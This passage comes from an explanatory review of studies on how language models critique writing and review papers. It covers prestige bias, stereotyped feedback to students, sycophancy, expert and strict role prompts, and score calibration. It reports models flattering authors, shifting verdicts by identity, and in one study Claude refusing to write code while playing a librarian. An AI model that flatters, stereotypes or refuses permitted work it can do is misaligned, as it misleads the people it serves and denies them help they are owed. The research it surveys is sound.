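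Other researchers have isolated the effect of prestige by having a model rate the same paper under different descriptions of its author. In *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), five models rated 600 ICLR submissions from 0 to 10 in steps of two points. Four of the five gave ratings that were 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on average when the author was described as having a high reputation rather than a low one. If each change was a single step, an average rise of 0.4 means that about one paper in five moved up. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper reports average gaps of both 0.32 and 0.18 for what appears to be the same set-up.

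The score gap was 0.39 points when the models received only the abstract and still 0.32 when they received the full main text. It should have shrunk more if the models were sensibly using reputation as evidence about things they couldn't see. They may have had other doubts that the text couldn't settle, such as whether the authors ran the experiments as described, but a fair reviewer would state those doubts instead of just lowering the score.

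It is less clear whether anonymity would help an obscure author. *When AI reviews science* (2026) tested the effect of adding one sentence about a paper's origin. "World-leading lab" raised the score by 0.25 points on average and "lesser-known institution" lowered it by 0.72, so obscure authors would gain most from hiding their affiliation. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found a different pattern when GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten published papers under invented names from four real universities. Naming an author cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, against an average rate of 6.7%. A less prestigious university added back only 0.5 points, so on these estimates even authors from such universities did better than anonymous ones. The wording may explain the difference, since "lesser-known" is mildly insulting, while the second study used only university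 names, such as "Bridgewater State University".

These experiments measured ratings and recommendations. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* also tested whether prestige changed how many errors the reviewers found, and reported no significant effect on scores or on errors found. One model's average score was 7.43 for anonymous authors, 7.44 for prestigious authors and 7.38 for other authors. This is some reassurance that prestige doesn't make critique less thorough, but the reviewers often missed errors anyway, which left little room for prestige to lower the number they found.

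A model may also have a slight preference that doesn't change its score. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth et al., 2025) compared ratings of the same papers under the names of higher- and lower-ranked universities. For accepted papers, the small model Ministral 8B gave both versions the same rating in 94.2% of comparisons. The researchers then averaged all the ratings the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7 average to 6.4. The version naming the higher-ranked university got the higher average in 68.6% of comparisons, and the other version did in 26.6%. A difference of a hundredth of a point was enough to count, so the bias was consistent in direction but not necessarily large.

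Some of the reviews openly mentioned the affiliation. One read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", and another raised the concern that a university in Lagos might lack resources. This is poor reasoning, but it is more honest than a silent adjustment because an editor can see it and discount it.

Newer models still react to names, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four documents under filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Claude". Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times. Labelling a document as AI-written changed the average score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, raising it for the Claude model and lowering it for the other two. But scores for a single document differed by as much as 0.85 points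 between two filenames.

Averages can hide such differences. Gemini 4 Argon gave "Chen" about 0.05 points less than "Sergey" overall. That average combines a bonus of 0.24 on an exam answer with a penalty of 0.35 on a book excerpt, so a user can't correct for a name by adding a fixed amount to the score. The way the model received the text also mattered. Through one service, the Claude model scored the exam answer 3.56 without an author's name and 4.25 with "Claude" in the filename. In a small follow-up run through Claude's own software, both versions scored about 5.6.

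Status may have a different effect when it belongs to the person asking. *User awareness in frontier models* reports that Claude graded other assistants' answers 0.11 points out of 10 more harshly when it believed the user was a prominent figure in AI. The effect is tiny, but its direction makes sense if a model expects an expert reader to have high standards.

### Feedback on the same essay for different students

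An identity cue can also change which parts of a text a critic discusses. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, gave four models 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14 years old. The models had to act as an English teacher and write comments that would "best address the student's needs". The researchers then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino", and left the essay unchanged. These are some of the words that became more or less common in the comments:

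| Description of the student | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | spelling, vocabulary, tense | evidence, reasoning, counterargument |
| Learning disability | try, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, argument |
| Unmotivated, compared with motivated | let's, great, love | structure, clarity, nuanced |
| Low-achieving, compared with high-achieving | spelling, error, unclear | depth, potential, nuanced |
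| Hispanic, compared with White | English, family, cultural | evidence, claim, counterargument |
| Female, compared with male | love, empathy, feel | data, detail, claim |

Some of these changes could be good teaching. A student learning English may need an explanation of a spelling rule that classmates already know. Short sentences may make advice easier to follow for a student with a learning disability, and encouragement may keep an unmotivated student reading. A teacher might even leave comments on the argument for a later draft, if the student knows they are coming.

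The standard drops when the comments demand less of the essay itself. An essay without evidence needs some, whoever wrote it, and a student who hears only about apostrophes may think the argument is fine. If a first-year student had written the breathing abstract, the critic could explain self-selection in plainer words and suggest a simple way to check the earlier marks, but it should still say that the comparison can't support the conclusion.

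Ethnicity and gender give a teacher much less reason to change their feedback. A teacher can judge how well a Hispanic student writes English from the essay, not from the student's ethnicity. Yet GPT-4o told one Asian student to capitalise "I" as a sign of self-respect, and GPT-3.5 suggested to a Black student that community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". These comments respond to stereotypes and don't help the students improve their arguments.

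A description of the student could make feedback harsher as well as softer. Students described as low achievers received curt spelling corrections, while those described as high achievers received suggestions for developing their ideas. This may widen the gap between them, because the students who most need to learn how to build an argument get less advice on developing one.

The size of these shifts is harder to judge. Tan and colleagues measured what share of the text was made up of the 20 words most typical of the comments for each description. For English language learners, the share was 4.9% without the description and about 3.8 percentage points higher with it. But the researchers had chosen these words because they were more common in the same comments, so some increase was inevitable. A word count also can't show whether a model overlooked a particular weakness. Names alone, such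 as Juan or Emily, had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. The study did not include the newest models (Education Week, 2026).

### Saying that someone else wrote it

Goedecke recommends telling the model that someone else wrote the text, because when asked only for criticism, the model still seemed to offer just enough to satisfy the request. Doing so could remove both the user's stake in the work and the prospect of replying to its author as reasons for leniency. The results on forum posts make this plausible, as does the earlier finding that models gave in more often to claims introduced with "I believe" than with "They believe".

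But people seldom say "I did not write this" unless they want some distance from the text, and Sharma and colleagues used the remark to suggest that the user disliked the work. If a model takes it that way, its bias shifts from flattery to fault-finding. The breathing study's author might then receive a confident objection as baseless as Claude 2's denial that sunlight contains all the visible colours. Goedecke's full prompt also gives the model permission to be critical, which may increase this risk.

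Instructions against flattery can have a similar effect. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers scored how positive Llama 3.1 8B's critiques were and treated lower scores as better. The average score was 49.4% without such an instruction, and 25.3% and 34.9% with two different versions. If 50% marks the point where a cue has no effect, as in Sharma and colleagues' test, the model had no overall bias towards praise before the instructions were added, and they made it harsher than it was without any cue.

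Less flattering feedback may also help authors less than they expect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which people revised their drafts after talking to an AI assistant with one of four personas, including one objective and two sycophantic. The objective persona's group added 14.65 words on average, and the other groups added between 6.69 and 8.88. Writing improved in every group, by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a 0-to-5 scale. After adjusting for the task and the quality of the first draft, the researchers found no significant difference between the personas. Candour may still be useful, because a well-written abstract can describe a study with a fatal flaw, and the experiment did not measure whether people learned of such flaws.

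The evidence so far on disclaiming authorship consists of Goedecke's experience and measurements of how favourable replies are. Neither shows whether a model has stopped flattering or started inventing faults. Researchers could test this by giving models sound and deliberately flawed versions of the same papers with "I wrote this", "A colleague wrote this", "I did not write this" or no mention of an author. If disclaiming authorship only removes flattery, models should catch more of the planted flaws without raising more false objections to the sound versions.

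## Expert roles and the depth of critique

A user who finds a model's feedback shallow can also give the model an expert role, by putting "You are an expert reviewer" above the breathing abstract. The user hopes that the model will then find more important flaws and argue them better, but it may only write more like an expert. To tell which has happened, researchers need to break depth down into things they can count.

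### Scoring a criticism for depth

Yang and colleagues did this with five coding schemes, most of them from education research. They applied two to the weaknesses listed in a review and three to its questions.

One scheme classifies criticisms of a paper by the kind of knowledge they address. A *factual* criticism points to missing information, and a *procedural* one concerns methods or experiments. A *conceptual* criticism questions the paper's assumptions, interpretation or contribution, and a *metacognitive* one questions whether the paper acknowledges its limits and its place in the field. Yang and colleagues treat conceptual and metacognitive criticism as *high-order*.

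The other scheme records how well the critic supports a criticism, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. "The sample is too small" is a bare claim and scores 1. A deeper criticism of the breathing study could contain all five of these elements:

| Element | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The gap in marks doesn't show that breathing exercises work. | 1 |
| Data | The 42 students in the session had volunteered for it. | 2 |
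| Warrant (why the data support the claim) | Volunteers may be more diligent, and diligent students tend to score higher anyway. | 3 |
| Backing (wider support for the warrant) | Researchers usually assign people to treatments at random to avoid this problem. | 4 |
| Rebuttal (an answer to a counterargument) | Perhaps weaker students were keener to volunteer, but without earlier marks the authors can't show that. | 5 |

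Each criticism gets the score of its highest-scoring element, and a review's *argument depth* is the average score of its criticisms. The deeper criticism therefore scores 5, and a review that made only these two criticisms would average 3. A criticism doesn't need to include every lower-scoring element, so a claim followed directly by a rebuttal also scores 5.

The objection about volunteers is easily more important than the one about sample size, but whether it is high-order depends on the wording. "The researchers let students choose their own group" concerns the method, so it is procedural, like the complaint about sample size. "The conclusion assumes that both groups would otherwise have scored the same" questions an assumption, so it is conceptual. A complaint that the paper exaggerates its field's interest in breathing exercises would also be high-order, even though the study's findings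 could easily hold regardless. The share of high-order criticism therefore measures what a critic talks about, but not whether it picks the most important flaws.

The schemes for questions record how much explanation a question requires, how many parts of the paper it connects and what it asks the authors to do. "How old were the students?" is shallow, concerns a single fact and asks only for a detail. "Why would ten minutes of breathing add 6 points, and could the volunteers' motivation explain the gap instead?" is deep because it asks about causes, and it connects the result to the recruitment, but it asks the authors only to explain their thinking. "Could you compare the groups' earlier marks and report whether the gap remains?" guides a revision. An author may find that request more useful, even if a coder rates it as less deep.

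### One model under two prompts

Yang and colleagues tested expert prompting on 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, of which 200 had been accepted, 200 rejected and 200 withdrawn. They gave Gemma 3 the full text of each paper and had it list weaknesses and questions. The standard prompt followed ICLR's instructions to reviewers. The expert prompt asked for the same kind of output but put more weight on the importance of the research, its theoretical contribution and its significance for the field. It also stressed robustness, alternative explanations, and the fit between claims, methods and evidence. Gemma then labelled every weakness and question in its own reviews and the human ones.

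| Measure | Human reviewers | Gemma, standard prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument depth, from 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Weaknesses that are high-order | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Weaknesses that are high-order and give reasons | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Question depth | 2.28 | 2.36 | 2.35 |
| Score for connecting parts of the paper | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Questions that guide revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

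Gemma's argument depth was already above the human average under the standard prompt, and the expert prompt raised it much further. The expert prompt increased the share of high-order weaknesses by only 2.9 percentage points, closing about two-fifths of the gap with humans. Gemma had also offered guidance for revision less often than humans did, and the expert prompt made it even less frequent.

Gemma gave reasons for about 31% of the high-order weaknesses it identified under the standard prompt, compared with about 93% under the expert prompt. This change accounts for nearly all of the increase in the third row, from 11.6% to 37.7%. If the expert prompt had changed only what Gemma criticised, and not how often it gave reasons, that figure would have risen to about 12.5%.

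Yang and colleagues conclude that the expert prompt mostly strengthened tendencies the model already had. In their larger comparison of more than 11,000 papers, questions that connect several parts of a paper were already 13.5 percentage points more common from Gemma under the standard prompt than from human reviewers, while questions that guide revision were 5.9 points less common. These differences were similar for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers. Yang and colleagues call it *formal amplification* when a prompt increases the outward signs of expert criticism but moves the model further from human reviewers, and *substantive convergence* when the increase brings the model closer to them.

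### Was the extra argument only form?

By this definition, any improvement a model makes on human reviewers counts as form. Yet the human average of 1.58 means that a typical criticism either made a bare claim or added a fact without explaining its relevance. Only about a fifth of the high-order human criticisms gave reasons. An author may well learn more from a critic that gives reasons more often than human reviewers do.

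Human reviews are also a doubtful reference point because models may have helped write them. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that models had substantially altered reviews at earlier AI conferences. In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem when comparing human and machine reviews. They kept only reviews that a detector judged at least 80% likely to be human. However, the detector's best detection rate on model-written reviews was 87.8%, and prompts that imitated human reviewing cut this by 40.3%. A filter like this can reduce the problem but can't guarantee that the remaining reviews are human.

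Yang and colleagues also report shares, which don't show the large change in the number of criticisms. The expert prompt produced about 7.6 weaknesses per paper. The standard prompt produced about 13.5 across the full collection, and a single human review contained about 6.9. Multiplying these numbers by the shares in the table gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses of each kind an author would receive. By this estimate, the expert prompt cut the high-order weaknesses in a review from about 5 to 3, the same as in a human review. But it raised the number of these that came with reasons from about 1.6 to 2.9, compared with 0.6 in a human review. An author might reasonably prefer three objections with reasons to five that mostly lack them.

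Some of that gain could come from how criticisms are counted, though. Suppose a critic of the breathing study mentions the small sample within the long objection about volunteers instead of listing it separately. The review then has one criticism that scores 5 instead of two that score 5 and 1, so its average rises from 3 to 5 even though it gives no new reasons. Gemma listed far fewer weaknesses under the expert prompt, so it may have combined some in this way.

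The labels for reasoning are also the least reliable. When Yang and colleagues checked 150 weaknesses by hand, Gemma's labels for whether a criticism gave reasons matched the human labels in only 65% of cases, and chance alone would produce about 50%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.307 for Gemma and 0.730 for another model, Qwen 3, on the same question. Random mistakes can't explain the jump in argument depth, because they make groups look more alike, but mistakes that depend on style could. If Gemma labels criticisms as reasoned because they contain phrases such as "this undermines the claim because", a prompt that makes those phrases more common will raise the score whether or not a reason follows.

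Yang and colleagues varied which model wrote the reviews and which labelled them, and most of the differences between people and Gemma under the standard prompt remained. They are more cautious about the loss of revision guidance under the expert prompt, which they report for the setting where Gemma both wrote and labelled the reviews.

A larger problem is that the labels don't measure whether a criticism is accurate. For example, "The result is unreliable, because the students marked their own exams, and people are generous to themselves" scores 3 because it gives a reason and explains why it matters. But nothing in the abstract suggests that the students marked their own exams. A rise in argument depth could therefore mean better reasoning or more elaborate mistakes.

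The best evidence for Yang and colleagues' reading is that the share of criticism about importance, theoretical contribution and significance for the field hardly changed, even though the prompt explicitly stressed them. The rise in argument depth is less surprising, because the prompt called for almost exactly what the score counts. A critic who considers alternative explanations will write rebuttals, and one who checks whether the evidence fits the claims will write warrants. The experiment shows fairly well that the prompt did little to redirect Gemma's criticism, but it doesn't show that the added reasons were empty.

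### Identity and instructions

Yang and colleagues describe their expert prompt by the concerns it stresses rather than by an identity it assigns, so their result may reveal little about the effect of telling a model "You are an expert reviewer." Many role prompts have the same ambiguity because they describe both a person and how that person should work.

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, used a design that can separate the two. It compares a neutral prompt with one that adds only a role, one that adds only a task and one that adds both. For critique, the added task could be an instruction to consider alternative explanations. These invented scores for argument depth show two possible outcomes:

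| Prompt | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Expert role only | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Instruction only | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 2.9 | 3.0 |

In outcome A, the role adds 0.1 with or without the instruction, so a user could drop the role and lose almost nothing. In outcome B, the role adds 0.1 by itself but 0.7 alongside the instruction, so it makes the instruction more effective. An experiment that compares only a prompt with neither part and a prompt with both would show a large improvement in either outcome, but it wouldn't show which part to keep.

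Xu applied the design to the internal activity of models with up to three billion parameters. When a model began its answer, adding the role's separate effect to the task's separate effect gave nearly the same next words as the real combination. This looks more like outcome A. But the sum worked only near the start of the answer, and the role's text in the prompt kept influencing what the model wrote afterwards.

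Xu also checked whether the models used words typical of their assigned roles, such as "scalability" for an engineer. The models reviewed three kinds of plan in each of eight roles. At least one of the role's words appeared near the start of 16 of these 24 reviews, compared with 1 of 24 when no role was assigned. Since Xu had taken the words from the role descriptions, some of the models may simply have echoed the prompt.

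Roles have a similar effect on reviews of research papers. Chen and colleagues had three models review papers as professors, students and industry experts, which changed both their scores and their vocabulary. As an industry expert, GPT-4o wrote more about "scalability" and "real-world" use, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shifted from theory towards "applications". These interests suit the role, but word counts don't measure the quality of the criticism. Without a role, "theoretical" was the top keyword for all three models, while it ranked lower for human reviewers. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that human reviewers wrote more conceptual criticism than Gemma, because a reviewer can ask for "more theoretical analysis" without questioning any of a paper's assumptions.

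### Changing only the role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, came closer to isolating the effect of identity. They collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and rewrote each one with and without the role, keeping the task and its constraints the same. A model judge marked the replies against a checklist written for the version without the role, so a reply couldn't earn credit just for sounding like a cardiologist.

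Expert depth on this checklist covered priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. On a five-point scale, it rose by 0.9 to 1.0 points in four Qwen 3.5 models, 0.5 in Gemini 3 Flash and 0.4 in GPT-5.4. It barely changed in Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain held when judges from other model families scored a sample and when Ji and colleagues adjusted for reply length. Three human raters also agreed well with the judge on depth.

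In one of their examples, a user wanted help detecting and preventing sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic way to build a prediction program. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the model also warned that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can make an injured brain swell. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. The prompt hadn't supplied this substantive warning, so the role seems to have drawn out knowledge that the model already had. However, this is one example that the researchers picked to illustrate the effect.

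The same roles made all eight models worse at following exact instructions, such as writing eight sentences or avoiding commas. The share of replies that met every constraint fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A user who asks a model to act as an expert reviewer and give exactly three objections may therefore be less likely to get three.

Assigning a role also tended to increase the number of specific details that nothing in the conversation supported. Ji and colleagues sorted 321 such cases from the largest Qwen model and found that about a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people, institutions or other entities. The increase was small and disappeared after they adjusted for length, which suggests that longer, more elaborate answers give the model more chances to invent details. A measure of critique would count a made-up trial as backing, so a critic of the breathing study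 could raise its own score from 3 to 4 by inventing one.

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested roles that described a person's life and character in several paragraphs, with almost no instructions on how to do the task. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 these roles and twelve programming problems. Two of the roles were software engineers, and neither made the code more correct, but there was little room for improvement because the models already passed 92% and 97% of the tests without a role.

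The third role was a research librarian, which the researchers included as a comparison. Claude's score fell to 67%, while GPT-5.5's fell only to 95%. In 55 of 60 replies, Claude pointed out that it was a librarian, not a programmer, and in 12 it wrote no code at all. Those 12 account for roughly three-quarters of its lost marks. Salomon and colleagues noticed this only after they had collected the replies, so it was not a planned test. Still, it shows that a role can change whether a model attempts a task, even one it can do. A critic playing a breathing teacher might similarly decline to discuss statistics, even if nobody told it to.

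### Expertise, clarity and accuracy

Depth can also reduce clarity. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions, with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which ones used a role.

| Prompt | Expertise | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
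| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| General expert role | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role chosen for the question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The overall average hardly changed because the gain in expertise and the loss of clarity nearly cancelled out. The general role was a phrase such as "You are an expert economist", whereas Xiao and colleagues designed the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology. The short phrase alone produced about two-thirds of the gain in expertise and about half of the loss of clarity, which gives a rough idea of how much the identity contributes. The detailed roles also led to noticeably longer answers, and the judge may have scored length or terminology as expertise. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this risk but, unlike Ji and colleagues, didn't adjust for length.

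Detailed roles scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) but lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). A critique involves both. A critique of the breathing study would advise the researchers on what to do next, but they may first need a plain explanation of why volunteers make a poor comparison group. An expert role could make that explanation harder to follow.

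*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Most of the models tested had seven or eight billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short one, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a long description. On open-ended questions, expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories. Scores for science answers rose by 0.60 points out of 10, while those for coding answers fell by 0.65. Each category had only ten questions, so the figures for individual categories are uncertain.

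In one example, a model correctly calculated that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totalling at least 3. When it played a mathematician, it miscounted the possible outcomes and got the answer wrong. The longer descriptions of this role said that the mathematician double-checks every calculation, so describing a character as careful evidently doesn't ensure that the model works carefully.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes a model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts. They built PRISM, which trains a model to imitate its own expert-role answers, but only on the kinds of request where those answers had been better. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall score was 71.8 without roles, 72.2 with a matching role for every question and 73.5 with PRISM. Accuracy on MMLU with PRISM was 71.7%, the same as without a role. This fits the idea that roles help with some requests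 and hurt on others.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report more positive results for accuracy in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions in subjects such as law, physics and mathematics. An expert role improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the type of role. Most of the improvements were small. Roles tailored to the question, such as an expert in elastic collisions, helped more than broad ones. Each step towards a narrower speciality added about 0.8 percentage points.

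But irrelevant details could lower accuracy sharply. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that they had a particular name or favourite colour, accuracy dropped by almost 30 points in the worst case. They scored each set of questions by the most harmful of twelve names or six colours, which overstates the effect of a typical name. Even if names had no effect, the worst of twelve would score lower by chance. On a test of 1,000 questions that a model gets 70% right, the difference would be about 2 points, so chance can't explain the largest drops.

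Larger models weren't reliably more resistant to irrelevant details in a role. Telling a model to ignore them, or having it answer without the role and then revise, helped only the models with 70 billion parameters or more. A user who gives an imaginary reviewer a name and hobbies to make the role more vivid could therefore make the model less accurate, especially if it is small.

### Why the results differ

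Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked the models to produce. On MMLU, Hu and colleagues had the model choose a letter without writing anything first. A role that encourages fuller explanations can't help with that, but it can still interfere with the choice. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on social-science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8% when the prompt described a highly capable and helpful assistant. Guessing would give 25%, so the description probably disrupted how the model picked a letter more than its knowledge of social science. Luz de Araujo and colleagues let models write out their answers and found much less harm from expert roles.

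The experiments also measured success differently. Ji and colleagues gave credit for discussing trade-offs and unusual cases, which a fuller answer can do even if its main conclusion is no better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave credit only for the correct answer. A large gain in depth from a role in the first experiment is therefore consistent with a negligible gain in accuracy in the second.

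The effect of a role also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth from the roles that helped Qwen 3.5, perhaps because it already gave fairly expert answers without them. Claude models can still take on roles, since Claude Opus 4.8 played the librarian much more fully than GPT-5.5 did. However, a model can respond strongly to a role without doing the task any better.

Critique combines two kinds of work that these experiments measured separately. A model has to notice that the breathing study compares volunteers with everyone else, which is like getting a test question right. It then has to explain why this matters, and that is closer to writing a good open-ended answer. The general experiments suggest that an expert role will help more with the explanation. Yang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since Gemma gave many more reasons but hardly changed what it criticised.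 None of these experiments planted flaws in papers and counted how many an expert role caught, so the role may still improve detection. But if a model has overlooked how the students ended up in their groups, an expert role may only improve its arguments about the flaws it did notice, such as the sample size.

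## Strict, lenient and hostile roles and the calibration of verdicts

Users can give a critic an attitude as well as an area of expertise. People who are tired of flattery often tell a model to be a strict reviewer, hoping it will notice more problems. An expert role can lead a model to argue its objections more fully, but a strict role may make it object more often without making it any better at telling flawed work from sound work. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, measures the tendency to object separately from the ability to tell the two apart.

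### Strictness and discernment

Suppose a set of papers contains 50 flawed passages and 50 sound ones. A neutral critic flags 30 of the flawed passages and 10 of the sound ones. When a user asks the critic to be strict, it flags 40 flawed passages and 20 sound ones. It catches more flaws, but its *precision*, the share of flagged passages that are flawed, falls from 75% to 67%.

The theory treats the critic like the suspicious reviewer described earlier, whose suspicion followed a bell curve in both groups and who objected to anything above a threshold. The neutral critic flags 60% of the flawed passages, so its threshold is 0.25 standard deviations below their average. It flags 20% of the sound passages, so the same threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above theirs. The two averages are therefore about 1.1 standard deviations apart. This distance, called *d-prime* (d′), measures the critic's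 *discernment*:

d′ = z(share of flawed passages flagged) − z(share of sound passages flagged).

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84. For the strict critic, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, which again gives a d′ of 1.1. The threshold has moved by about 0.6 standard deviations, but the critic is no better at telling the two kinds of passage apart. The table adds three other invented critics.

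| Critic | Flawed passages flagged | Sound passages flagged | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 13 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 87% | 1.1 |
| Neutral | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 75% | 1.1 |
| Strict | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 67% | 1.1 |
| Hostile | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 58% | 1.1 |
| More discerning | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 1.7 |

The hostile critic would rank first if only the flaws caught were counted. With so few passages, an estimate of d′ could easily be off by 0.5 in either direction, so an experiment would need several hundred passages to reliably distinguish the strict critic from the more discerning one.

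A stricter threshold can still be worth having. The neutral and strict critics each make 30 mistakes, but if missing a flaw is three times as bad as raising a false alarm, the strict critic's mistakes do less harm overall. Strictness is less useful when flaws are rare. If only 10 of the 100 passages were flawed, the neutral critic's precision would be 25% and the strict critic's 18%, so more than four in five of the strict critic's objections would be wrong.

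A critic that takes two points off every paper's score is stricter but no more discerning, because it still ranks the papers in the same order. To learn whether a role improves discernment, researchers therefore have to look at the order of the scores as well as their average.

### Hostile, careless and senior reviewers

In their 2024 simulation of a conference, Jin and colleagues assigned some of the model reviewers a character, which could be responsible or irresponsible, well-meaning or malicious, and knowledgeable or not. Each paper had three reviewers, who at first saw only the paper and their own assessment. The initial score averaged 5.05 out of 10 when no reviewer had an assigned character, 4.75 when one was irresponsible, and 4.42 when one was malicious.

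The malicious reviewer was harsher than these averages suggest, because each average includes two ordinary reviewers. If those two scored as usual, the malicious one must have given about 3.2, which is close to the average of 3.35 after discussion when all three reviewers were malicious. With a responsible, well-meaning or knowledgeable reviewer, the average stayed within 0.07 points of the baseline, perhaps because the model already wrote like such a reviewer by default.

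Because the simulation's acceptance rate was fixed, a reviewer who marked every paper down equally would not have changed any decisions. With one malicious reviewer, only 63% of decisions matched the baseline, compared with about 56% for two random selections of the same size, so the reviewer had also changed the papers' order. But a knowledgeable reviewer barely changed the average score and still lowered the match to 68%, so much of the reordering may come from the instability that also affected the simulation's other comparisons. Jin and colleagues did not test whether any type of reviewer made the decisions more accurate.

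A prompt can also determine which side of the acceptance line a model's score falls on, regardless of the paper's quality. *Gen-Review* (2025) compared reviews from prompts that pushed the model towards a negative or a positive verdict. Every negatively prompted review gave a score in the rejection range, usually a 4. The positively prompted reviews almost always gave an 8 or 9, and only two gave a 7.

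Roles that don't mention strictness can change scores too. When Chen and colleagues compared academic and industry roles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a score of 8 about 58% more often as a PhD student than without a role, and 54% more often as a professor. GPT-4o gave the most 8s as an industry expert, 51% more than without a role. No role increased the number of 8s from DeepSeek-V3 by more than 21%.

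These results show no pattern of professors being harder to please than students, though a user might expect one. They also don't show whether the extra 8s went to better papers. Even without a role, the models tended to score rejected papers higher than human reviewers did, so a role that produced more 8s probably made their calibration worse.

### Strict prompts and the ranking of papers

The best evidence on whether strictness improves discernment comes from Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, each under ten different prompts, and compared the scores with the average human rating. They also calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the human reviewers put the papers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. These are eight of the ten prompts:

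| Prompt | Average over-rating | Average size of error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form only | 1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| With conference guidelines and an area chair's selectivity | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| The same, with past scores and an instruction to mark down | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |
| Standard | 1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Critical | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| Constructive | 1.30 | 1.45 | 0.389 |
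| Expert in the field | 1.36 | 1.50 | 0.415 |
| Quick | 1.36 | 1.49 | 0.407 |

Telling the model to be as selective as an area chair, and to choose the lower score when undecided, removed most of the over-rating but did little to improve the ranking. A prompt with the conference guidelines but not the area chair guidance had a correlation of 0.399, so adding that guidance may even have made the ranking slightly worse. The critical prompt also lowered scores without improving the ranking, and the expert prompt ranked papers about as well as the quick one.

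The area chair prompt cut the average error from 1.58 to 0.94 points without making the model any better at judging papers relative to each other. With the basic prompt, the model's scores were 1.46 points too high on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of 1.16 points around that average. If the errors followed a bell curve, subtracting 1.46 points from every score would leave an average error of about 0.92, roughly what the area chair prompt achieved.

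In the most heavily adjusted prompt, the model was told to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about a point, or by up to two if the paper had noticeable weaknesses. Its average rating was almost identical to the human one, but it ranked the papers worse than under any other prompt, so a good average can be misleading. Qin and colleagues changed several instructions at once in both this prompt and the area chair prompt, so it is unclear which change had which effect.

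Two people reviewing the same paper differed by 1.4 points on average, which limits how closely any critic could match human ratings. But the correlations in the table are well below that limit. A small language model that the researchers trained to predict human ratings from the text reached a correlation of 0.607 on papers it had not seen, so the papers contained more information about those ratings than DeepSeek-V3.2 used under any of the prompts.

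A strict prompt may also leave a critic's biases in place. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 ICLR papers in ways meant to change the presentation but not the science. For example, one version of a paper emphasised how its results compared with earlier work, and another played the comparison down. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the versions under a standard and a strict prompt. The strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the model not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

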